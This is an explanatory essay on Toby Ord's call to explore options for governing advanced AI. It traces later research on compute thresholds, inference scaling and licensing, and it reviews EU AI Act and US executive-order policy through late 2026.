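# Toby Ord's recommendation to explore options for governing advanced AI

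## What did Ord recommend, and why did he leave it so open?

Toby Ord is a moral philosopher at the University of Oxford. His early work on global health and poverty led him to create Giving What We Can, a society whose members had pledged more than 1.5 billion dollars to effective charities by the time the Los Angeles Review of Books interviewed him about his next subject, existential risk. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that getting safely through the resulting period of danger is the defining challenge of our time. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six.

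In Appendix F of the book, Ord lists about fifty policy and research recommendations, sorted by risk. Four are under the heading "Unaligned Artificial Intelligence", where "unaligned" means that a system's goals differ from what people want. In three of these, Ord asks for international collaboration on safety and risk management, technical research on aligning advanced AI with human values, and technical research on other safety measures, such as secure containment and tripwires (alarms that go off when a system starts to misbehave). The remaining one reads, in full, "Explore options for the governance of advanced AI." Governance here covers the laws, institutions, agreements and norms that shape how people build and use AI.

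Ord's recommendation to explore options for governing advanced AI is less specific than those he made for pandemics and nuclear weapons. He wanted governments to raise the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention from $1.4 million to $80 million, and he wanted the United States and Russia to renew New START, an arms control treaty that would otherwise lapse in February 2021. None of his four AI recommendations includes a sum, a date, a treaty or the name of an agency.

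The appendix ends with a dozen general recommendations, and one opens with the same words as the AI recommendation: "Explore options for new international institutions aimed at reducing existential risk", from the incremental to the revolutionary. An international body for AI would fall under both recommendations. Some of the general ones are firmer, such as the one that each major power appoint a senior official responsible for existential risks foreseeable within twenty years. But Ord wrote "investigate possibilities" for making it an international crime to recklessly impose extinction risk. He seems to have used "explore" and "investigate" where he thought the world needed something but did not yet know what.

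### The vocabulary

"Advanced AI" has no sharp boundary. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, used the term for systems substantially more capable and dangerous than those of 2018. Current systems passed that threshold some time ago. A more lasting definition is AI near or beyond human ability across most cognitive tasks, and the systems leading up to it. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model loses the label as better ones appear.

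Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion adjustable values and 10 trillion fragments of training data takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Inference compute is the computing power used to run the model after training. It grows with the number of users and with how long the model runs for each answer. Ord wrote in 2025 about what the growth of inference compute means for governance.

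### The reasoning in the book

Ord gave unaligned AI the highest estimate of any risk he considered. In *Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations*, a commentary drafted in April 2020, Michael Aird noted that the length of Ord's lists of recommendations only loosely follows the size of his risk estimates. The length of the AI list doesn't closely match its estimate either.

| Risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | Items in Appendix F |
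|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | about 1 in 10 | 4 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 | 6 |
| Other risks of human making, such as locked-in dystopias and nanotechnology | about 1 in 50 | 0 |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 | 7 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 | 8 |
| Asteroids, comets, supervolcanoes and stellar explosions together | about 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

Ord's one-in-ten estimate is the product of two rougher numbers, which he explained in *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He saw about a 50% chance that someone would build AI more intelligent than humanity this century, and about a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future, which multiply to give 0.1. He based the 50% on surveys of experts and the public and on his own knowledge of the field, and the 20% mostly on the difficulty that alignment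 researchers were having. He did not claim that these numbers were precise. He thought someone who said 2% would not be far from his view and would have reason to act in much the same way. He also counted it as an existential catastrophe if people survived at the mercy of a system with other goals, so he was not claiming that AI would kill everyone.

Ord explains why the problem needs governance as well as engineering in the book's thirteen pages on AI, which the post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces. He thought that researchers might build the technology even if they could see that it was extremely dangerous. Beliefs about the danger vary, so the people who think it is small (or who welcome machines in control) will take the final steps. A developer that puts the risk at 10% may also judge that going ahead is in its own interest, if it collects most of the benefits while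 everyone shares the danger. A government can step in within its own country, but countries face the same incentives, because a state that goes slowly may fear that others will "seize the prize". Ord saw no easy way to resolve this. Treaties looked exceptionally hard to him, since checking compliance is even more difficult for AI than for biological weapons.

Ord wrote that the risk was "not an argument for abandoning AI", only for due caution, and he expected AI to help against other existential risks. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *The Precipice*, the book's seventh chapter takes the same view of technology in general, which is that humanity should foster protective technologies, manage dangerous ones carefully, and not halt progress altogether. Ord also thought humanity would lose little by being patient. Galaxies recede beyond our reach every year, but he put the yearly loss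 at about one part in five billion of what humanity could ever attain. These remarks leave room for slowing AI down, though Ord did not ask for that in 2020. By 2026 he was making the case for a moratorium, a halt that lasts until someone decides to lift it.

### Why "explore"

Near the end of the seventh chapter of *The Precipice*, Ord gives a list of things not to do that begins with "Don't regulate prematurely". He writes that regulation may be very useful at the right time, but that people knew very little about how best to use it, and that "pushing for ill-considered regulation would be a major mistake". In the pages on AI, he also writes that the people who worried most about it agreed with the sceptics that human-level AI was decades away, and that they "typically suggest research on alignment, not regulation".

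Ord was blunter in conversation with Wiblin and colleagues, telling them that it is very easy to create bad policy, and easier still for an academic to propose something no government could implement. He had noticed that people who correctly diagnose a big problem often spend much less time on the remedy, then pick the most obvious one and promote it. He wanted the book to remain relevant over time, so he mainly recommended research and included only safe policy recommendations.

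*The Precipice* also reflects what Ord could see in about 2019, because, as he later pointed out, an author has to settle the text of a book long before it appears. His leading examples of AI progress were systems that had mastered chess, Go and Atari games, so a law he drafted then might well have been about game-playing agents.

Ord also could not have borrowed a finished policy from specialists. Dafoe wrote in 2018 that governments and firms were asking for guidance, but that "scholarly attention to the AI revolution remains negligible". His research agenda consists largely of questions. One cluster concerns what AI can do and how fast it improves, another how firms, states and publics behave, and another what institutions people would ideally create. That last cluster, where a reader would look for policy options, takes up four of about fifty pages. To show what the field was for, Dafoe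 described a leading laboratory that expects a big push to give it superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion or cyber-operations within 6 to 24 months. He asked what anyone should tell the laboratory or its government, and what international arrangements would keep firms and countries from a dangerous race. He left these problems for others to work on and warned readers not to expect strong advice about which to take first.

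In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) proposed criteria for policy but went no further. To avoid relying on a single moral theory, they looked for directions in which the prospect of superintelligence should shift the views of people with almost any outlook. Suppose someone today gives economic equality a weight *X*. Under the special circumstances *Y* that superintelligence would bring, that person should perhaps give it a different weight, *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*), where *f* might simply add the same amount for everyone. Repeating this for many values and starting points produces a field of arrows with no single destination, which is why they use the term "vector field".

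Bostrom and colleagues group the directions in which they want policy to move under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process. Even the goals under efficiency can conflict, because a good policy would direct more careful effort to safety and make a reckless race less likely, but would also bring the benefits soon enough for people now alive to enjoy them. How much delay to accept for more safety depends on one's values, and the method doesn't settle that. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged that concrete policy options meeting their criteria "will require further work". Ord had commented on both pieces of research, so he knew how few concrete options there were.

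In 2020 Dafoe predicted that any attempt to draft a blueprint for the international control of AI many years in advance would almost certainly fail, because too much would depend on details that nobody could foresee. He was thinking of 1945 and 1946, when the effort to bring nuclear weapons under international control depended on espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the quirks of individual negotiators. He still thought planning was worthwhile. He guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from things other than its direct findings, mainly from people becoming competent, connected and credible enough to help when needed.

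### Is the item too vague to fail?

Aird liked the list and thought none of the recommendations were bad. He was surprised by what it left out, above all by the empty row for "other anthropogenic risks", to which Ord gave about twenty times the probability of nuclear war. On AI, he thought the list lacked work on what human values are and how they fit together, research on "agent foundations" (roughly, the theory of what an ideal reasoner would be), and more formal statement and criticism of the arguments for AI risk. He did not comment on the governance item. He guessed that the row was empty because Ord wanted only relatively concrete items that someone could act on immediately.

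That guess fits the items on treaties and laboratory accidents, but it poorly fits the governance item, which is among the least concrete in the appendix. Ord's own explanation, that he was mostly offering research directions and distrusted his policy ideas, fits more of the list.

A harsher reader than Aird could object that Ord recommends nothing specific. He does not say who should explore the options, by when, or how they would know they had done enough. Even a single seminar would satisfy the wording, so the recommendation could hardly go unfulfilled, and it gives very little guidance to a government or funder deciding how to spend money.

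The best reply is to read the recommendation together with Ord's pages on AI, because the obstacles he describes there amount to a specification. A useful option must restrain developers who think the danger is small, survive rivalry between states, and let each side check on the other. The Asilomar AI Principles, which AI researchers agreed on in 2017 and Ord treats as a sign of progress, fail that test. They say that developers must plan for catastrophic risks and reduce them in proportion to their expected impact, but as a statement of principle they cannot restrain a developer who disagrees. On this reading, "explore options" meant finding something that does better, and we can later check whether anyone did. Dafoe's view of planning also supports Ord, because if the main product of planning is capable people, the breadth of his request is less of a drawback than it seems.

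The reply does not cover timing. Ord wrote that regulation might be useful "at the right time" but did not say how to recognise that time. "Early action is higher leverage, but more easily wasted", he writes in a line that SuperSummary quotes, and this favours exploring first if advanced AI is decades away. But the 2016 expert survey he relied on gave a 10% chance that AI would outdo human workers at every task by 2025. He also retells a story about the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, who disagreed over what caution required when an atomic bomb was still speculative. Fermi wanted to play the possibility down, while Szilard wanted to assume that the bomb would come and prepare for it. By Szilard's standard, a one-in-ten chance of having only about five years was a reason to ask for a few worked-out proposals early, in case the long timelines were wrong, but Ord does not ask for any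 in Appendix F.

Ord moved on to specifics fairly soon. *Future proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) made recommendations to British policymakers on AI, biosecurity, risk management and the funding of research on extreme risks.

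## Which ways of governing AI have researchers worked out?

When *The Precipice* came out, much of the research Ord was asking for happened at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. GovAI was part of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group founded by Nick Bostrom that lists Ord's book among its own. That same year, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds. GovAI became an independent non-profit in 2021, when its founder, Allan Dafoe, moved to DeepMind, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

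The field grew anyway. GovAI had about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024 and 40 at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its spending nearly doubled in 2025, to $11.9 million. About 9,700 people applied for its three-month fellowship in 2024, up from 670 the year before, and 36 took part. Applications to the Institute for Law & AI's research fellowship also rose, from 638 to 6,089 in a year, according to LawAI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Ord sits on GovAI's board and works at another centre, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

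Head counts for the whole field are rough. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 100 people worked full-time in non-technical AI safety (policy, governance and advocacy) in 2022 and 500 in 2025. He looked at team pages and LinkedIn, then made an intuitive guess. Some of the growth is probably due to better counting, since one reader noticed that his revisions of the technical count kept adding people who had been working for years. But the number of researchers who use the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar also rose from 45 to over 300, so most of the growth looks real. The field is still small compared with, for example, Britain's green sector, which had around 690,900 jobs in 2023.

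### What was on the list

Matthijs Maas's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* (2023) separates research that clarifies the problem, research on who could act and by what means, and concrete policy proposals. The field had developed since Dafoe's 2018 agenda, and researchers had by then proposed using existing laws and agencies, pausing AI development temporarily or permanently, licensing developers, setting safety practices for laboratories, controlling inputs such as chips, and creating new national agencies, treaties and international institutions.

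Maas listed ideas that people had proposed, whether or not anyone had worked them out. He found less organised work on drafting proposals than on describing the problem, and he guessed that he had caught at most about 70% of the relevant research.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and assess how much risk each would leave. They also list about 400 open research questions, grouped by response.

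| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States build the means to stop AI development, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| The US government races to build advanced AI and control it alone | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| States slow each other down by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

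Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favour the halt, and assigned the grades themselves. The grades also make the halt look a little better because they describe the risks once a scenario is in place and leave out the difficulty of bringing a halt about, which the agenda lists separately as a drawback. Still, the agenda is useful for seeing what the options depend on. Both the halt and the sabotage scenario assume that building a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips that outsiders can find.

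### Why chips?

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is by far the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons.

Computing power is detectable because a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips in one large data centre, which draws a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the class used to train GPT-4 existed in 2023. Computing power is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. By contrast, anyone can copy a public algorithm for free, and the US government failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips are easy to count, and their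 speed and memory are easy to measure. Finally, very few firms can make advanced chips. In 2024 one Dutch company, ASML, built all the machines that print the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured most of those chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing the ones that data centres use. This concentration could fade as other countries build up their own industries.

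Sastry and colleagues describe how a government could use computing power to govern AI. The most modest use is visibility, or knowing who is building what. A government could require cloud companies and developers to report large training runs, or keep an international register of chips. It could also use its control over chips for allocation, for example by giving researchers computing power for defensive or public-interest projects, or by slowing the overall pace of AI.

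Enforcement is the most ambitious use and the least ready. One idea is to limit physically how fast chips can exchange data with chips outside a small group. Training a very large model requires constant fast communication among thousands of chips, so the limit would hinder such training while leaving smaller jobs alone. Another is to require several parties to approve a risky training run before the hardware will carry it out. The authors disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable at all. They warn about surveillance, leaked trade secrets and concentrated power, and want governments to leave small-scale computing out of it. (Similar hardware could help states check on one another, a subject for the discussion of treaties below.)

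Most actual policy has used something simpler, a compute threshold: an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion adjustable values, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion word fragments. The rule of thumb from earlier gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but well under half the 10²⁶ threshold in a 2023 US executive order, so the model exceeds only the EU threshold. The method is attractive because a developer can do this calculation before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

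### Ord's objection to thresholds

A threshold on training is based on the assumption that a model's abilities are more or less fixed once training ends. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this stopped being true when companies began getting better answers by letting models run for longer. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and its scores on a hard mathematics test rose with the computing power used on each question.

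Ord offers a rough conversion rate. Earlier studies suggested that ten times more inference compute often helps as much as three to ten times more training compute. Counting in powers of ten, this gives approximately

effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra inference.

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, because the four extra powers of ten in inference count as 2.8 in training (24 + 2.8 = 26.8). Its training compute would be below both legal thresholds, but it would perform like a model above both. By the same formula, Llama 3.1 405B would need only about four times its normal inference compute to match a model at the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold.

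The formula shouldn't be given much weight. One of the two studies behind it was about board games, and Ord himself says that the gains are largest where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. Many methods also stop improving after a certain amount of running time. But these limits offer little reassurance to a regulator worried about catastrophe, because the method would only need to work on a few dangerous tasks.

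Ord thinks that counting inference as well would change what kind of law it is, because thresholds are meant "to regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and the new total would depend on how somebody uses the model. The total would also be hard to observe. In a May 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that a company that ran its model a million times longer than normal for one internal project would use no more computing power than a million ordinary users, which might not stand out in its overall consumption. He also considers a lower threshold for models trained to use long reasoning, which he finds workable but messy.

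Companies can also spend inference compute inside the training process, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. The program chose moves in the game of Go by combining intuition with a long search through possible continuations. DeepMind then trained the intuition to predict what the combination would have chosen, added search to the improved intuition, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days, the program without search played at about the level of a human professional, and with search it played far above any human. Ord does not know whether the same loop would work for language models. If it did, a company might greatly improve its models without releasing them. The compute would count towards a training threshold, but rules that apply only at release would not reveal the progress to anyone outside the company, so he wants companies to disclose what their best internal models can do.

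Ord has softened his conclusion slightly. In early 2025 he wrote that rapid growth of inference at deployment would "derail" governance by training thresholds. By October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), he wrote that it would "potentially undermine" measures that rely on them.

Better algorithms also make compute thresholds less effective. Ord cites an estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 fell about fourfold a year, from better algorithms and cheaper chips together. Only the algorithmic improvements affect a threshold, because it counts operations, not dollars. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ a little over three years later, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss it. Sastry and colleagues add that small specialised models can be dangerous in one area without needing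 much compute.

People have suggested several alternatives to thresholds based on training compute. Duties could begin when tests find a dangerous ability, whatever the model's size. This targets what regulators care about, but the model must exist before anyone can test it, and tests can miss dangerous abilities. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), would attach the duties to companies that spend heavily on AI research instead of to individual models. This would cover inference as well as training, because the duties apply however a company uses its chips, but it would miss a small newcomer with a good idea. Ord doubts that anyone can make training thresholds work, but he does not oppose governing compute in general. Cloud companies own many of the chips and could be required to check who their customers are, as banks do. Governing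 compute this way gets harder if inference grows, because companies can spread inference over many sites more easily than training.

The position that seems to be prevailing, described in *Beyond Training* (2026), is that training thresholds remain useful as a first screen but can't be the whole system. The paper sorts the measures that could supplement them into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how ready each is on a four-point scale. According to the paper, engineers who design such tools and lawyers who propose duties mostly ignore each other. Using a threshold only as a screen avoids most of Ord's objection, because the threshold then determines whom the regulator examines first without settling who is dangerous.

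### Licensing

Sastry and colleagues argue that when a regulator has picked out one of the most capable AI models, waiting to police harmful uses, as regulators do in most industries, would be too late. Running a single copy of a model takes little computing power, so nobody can find every copy once people have shared or stolen it. Harm can also spread well beyond the place where the model is running, for example if someone uses it to design a new pathogen.

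*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, is the best-known proposal for what should happen earlier. It first proposes that experts from government, industry, universities and civil society agree on standards for careful developers. The initial standards it suggests would have developers assess the risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, base the release decision on the findings, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. In later work that GovAI summarises, Anderljung and others compare broad principles ("AI systems should be safe and secure") with detailed rules about which test to run, and recommend choosing between them for each requirement.

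The next step is registration and reporting. Developers would tell the government about their most capable models, including test results, and the law would protect employees who report problems. Without this, a regulator would have to rely on public announcements alone.

Anderljung and colleagues also offer options for securing compliance, in order of increasing severity. Companies might follow the standards voluntarily. A supervisory authority might have the power to investigate and punish those that don't. Or the state might require developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, and potentially before training one. Aviation, banking and drug manufacturing are already regulated in a similar way. If the regulator found a breach after granting a licence, it could fine the developer or withdraw permission.

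Under supervision, a developer may go ahead until the authority objects, whereas under licensing it may not start until the authority agrees. Licensing therefore addresses Ord's worry about a developer who sincerely thinks the danger is small, because that developer no longer decides whether to proceed, but it does nothing about developers in other countries.

### The case against

Licensing tends to favour companies that are already large. Paperwork, audits and lawyers cost about as much for a small firm as for a big one, and established companies can shape the standards to fit what they already do. The industry's role in the debate adds to this concern. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and *Frontier AI Regulation* had several authors who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Defenders answer that the rules would cover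 only the few most capable models and leave start-ups alone. That is true at first, but a start-up would come under the rules just as it became a serious rival. A regulator with its own experts would be harder to capture, but such experts are hard to find. GovAI calls expertise inside key institutions "uncomfortably scarce", and its own former fellows go to AI companies as well as governments.

A related fear is about power more than money. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching group fast.ai, replied to the proposal within days in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that if AI really is that powerful, restricting it to licensed companies and the governments above them gives those few people an enormous advantage over everybody else. He preferred to regulate how AI is used. Sastry and colleagues list centralised power among the risks of controlling compute, and suggest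 adding procedural safeguards and limiting controls to cases where acting in advance is justified. These measures are sensible, but they wouldn't restrain a regulator that breaks the law, which Howard's worry also covers.

Licensing works worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A regulator can withdraw a licence but cannot recall a file that people have copied thousands of times. It would therefore have to be very sure a model was safe before allowing its release, which might amount to a ban for the most capable models. Supporters of open release think this would be a serious loss, because outsiders can study open models and build on them without asking a company's permission. Ord's work on inference makes the dispute somewhat less sharp. If much of a model's ability comes from the computing power spent while running it, a free copy is less useful to an ordinary user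 or a thief. But he adds that someone with plenty of chips could make a modest open model much more capable, which is the most important exception for security.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the approach of keeping dangerous AI in few hands. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that it cannot last, because the cost of building any given ability keeps falling and a single leak is enough to defeat it. Meanwhile, they argue, it leaves society dependent on a few companies and poorly prepared for its failure. They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover. Most of the defences they propose are outside the model. For example, a marketer and a fraudster can make the same request for a persuasive email, so the model can't distinguish between them, but an email filter can often catch the fraud. They do support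 some rules for developers, such as transparency requirements and whistleblower protection.

Much of this is compatible with licensing. Anderljung is also an author of *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which proposes adaptation as a complement to restrictions. According to GovAI's summary, the paper accepts that restrictions become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they block good uses along with bad ones. The main disagreement is over whether some harms are too large or too sudden to absorb. Biology is the usual example, and Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence there because biological weapons look much easier to make than to stop. In a report for GovAI, Luca Righetti estimated the risk if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance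 of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, which would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. The experts and forecasters who reviewed the estimate arrived at similar central estimates, with wide uncertainty, and Righetti notes that countermeasures could lower the risk a good deal.

A resilient society might cope if it has time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to have that time, because they think AI's effects will spread over decades. Evidence from biology suggests it will have less. In 2025, GovAI researchers and others asked specialists and forecasters when language models would reach certain biological abilities. The typical answer was after 2030, but models had already reached them.

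## What have the European Union and the United States tried?

The European Union has put a compute threshold into law, with a regulator to enforce it. The US government adopted its own threshold in 2023 and dropped it less than fifteen months later. It now oversees the most capable models mostly through arrangements that companies are formally free to refuse, though people disagree about whether a company could refuse in practice.

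### The EU AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Most of it governs particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or scoring people for credit. Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The provider of such a model must document how it works, give information to the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

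Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that a model is among the most capable and could do serious damage across the Union, for example to public health or security. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, and can change the threshold as technology changes. The threshold therefore serves as a first screen, as *Beyond Training* recommends. The Commission can respond if better algorithms or longer running times make a model below the threshold dangerous, but only once it has noticed the model.

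The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act leaves the details open, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, which came out in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, companies must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Loss of control is the risk that led Ord to ask for governance. Companies must also decide in advance how much risk they will accept and what they will do if a model exceeds that level.

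Signing the code is voluntary, but following it is an easier way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine providers until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models already on the market when the rules began, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

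The Commission acts through its AI Office, which has three powers of increasing severity, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Office can demand documents, access and evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, take the model off the European market. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. That is a large fine, but a company that expected to be first to superintelligence might decide to pay it.

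This is supervision rather than licensing, as defined earlier, because a provider needs no permission to release a model. The difference matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. The rules apply to models that providers place on the European market, so it is also unclear how far they cover models that a company uses only internally, which are the ones Ord wanted disclosure about.

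By December 2026 the AI Office had held its powers for four months, too short a time to judge them. The Commission opened an investigation of Musk's chatbot Grok over sexualised images in January 2026, but it brought that case under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), so the case doesn't test the AI Act.

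In June 2026 the European Parliament and national ministers adopted the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed much of the Act. The duties for high-risk uses, which were due in August 2026, now begin in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the think tank FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Providers also got until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content, as the law firm VdA notes. The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, starting on the same date. The delay is a real loss for job applicants rejected by an algorithm, but the omnibus did not change the duties on frontier models, which are the ones that bear on existential risk.

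### Biden's threshold and the state laws

President Joe Biden set the first US threshold in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the government about its plans, its protection against theft and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because even a small specialised model could be dangerous. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry, and the order gave officials no power to stop a release.

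Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could remove the threshold on his own because Congress had never written it into law.

Some states passed their own laws on frontier models, starting with California in September 2025, followed by New York and Illinois. California's law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowing employees. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. These laws are binding but mostly require disclosure, so a company can largely comply by publishing an unambitious safety plan and following it. They have still influenced Congress. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the safety-plan requirements in one federal draft, the Great American AI Act, closely follow the state laws.

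Trump tried to stop the states in December 2025 with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his officials found too onerous. People who favour a single national rule argue that developers can't work well under fifty different sets of rules. That is a reasonable argument for a federal law, but in 2025 no federal law on frontier safety existed to replace the state ones. The order also could not cancel any state law by itself, because that takes Congress or a court.

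### Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the administration became more interested in seeing models before their release. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. In an earlier draft, the period was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

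This threshold depends on what a model can do, which avoids Ord's objection that training compute is becoming a poor guide to ability. But the tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws would not meet the threshold.

The whole scheme is formally voluntary. Trump added a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. He justifies cooperation in the opening of the order by arguing that the United States leads in AI partly because his administration refuses "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". A voluntary scheme also has practical advantages, because a president can set one up in weeks without waiting for Congress, and engineers who are cooperating may explain more than they would under a legal demand.

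The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agrees that early access could help agencies find dangers sooner, but says the scheme might fail if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short to find the problem. It also sees federal policy continuing to shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. Ord was mainly concerned with AI safety.

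### Is it licensing after all?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to both. Under US law, giving a controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the country, so a company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to block everyone, including Americans. In August, five Democratic senators asked whether the administration planned to use export law in this way, and which officials decide whether a company may release a model (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

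OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave access only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. On 3 August, an official confirmed that the administration had since finished the voluntary framework that Order 14409 called for, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

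The framework was still unpublished in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, described the result as a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Adam Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, which had published his full argument in August as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that together they do, because the administration now sets the standards, decides who gets early access, and determines when the public may use a model. OpenAI agreed to the delay, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

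The evidence for this is one use of export controls and one delayed launch, and no outsider knows what would have happened if OpenAI had said no. Still, OpenAI acted as though it needed permission, and I would call a system "licensing" if companies act that way.

The arrangement also lacks most of what Anderljung and colleagues wanted from a licensing regime, because the standards are secret and no statute limits the officials' power. Conner worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. Howard has a similar fear about concentrated power. A few days before the export controls, Heath (2026) criticised the order in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

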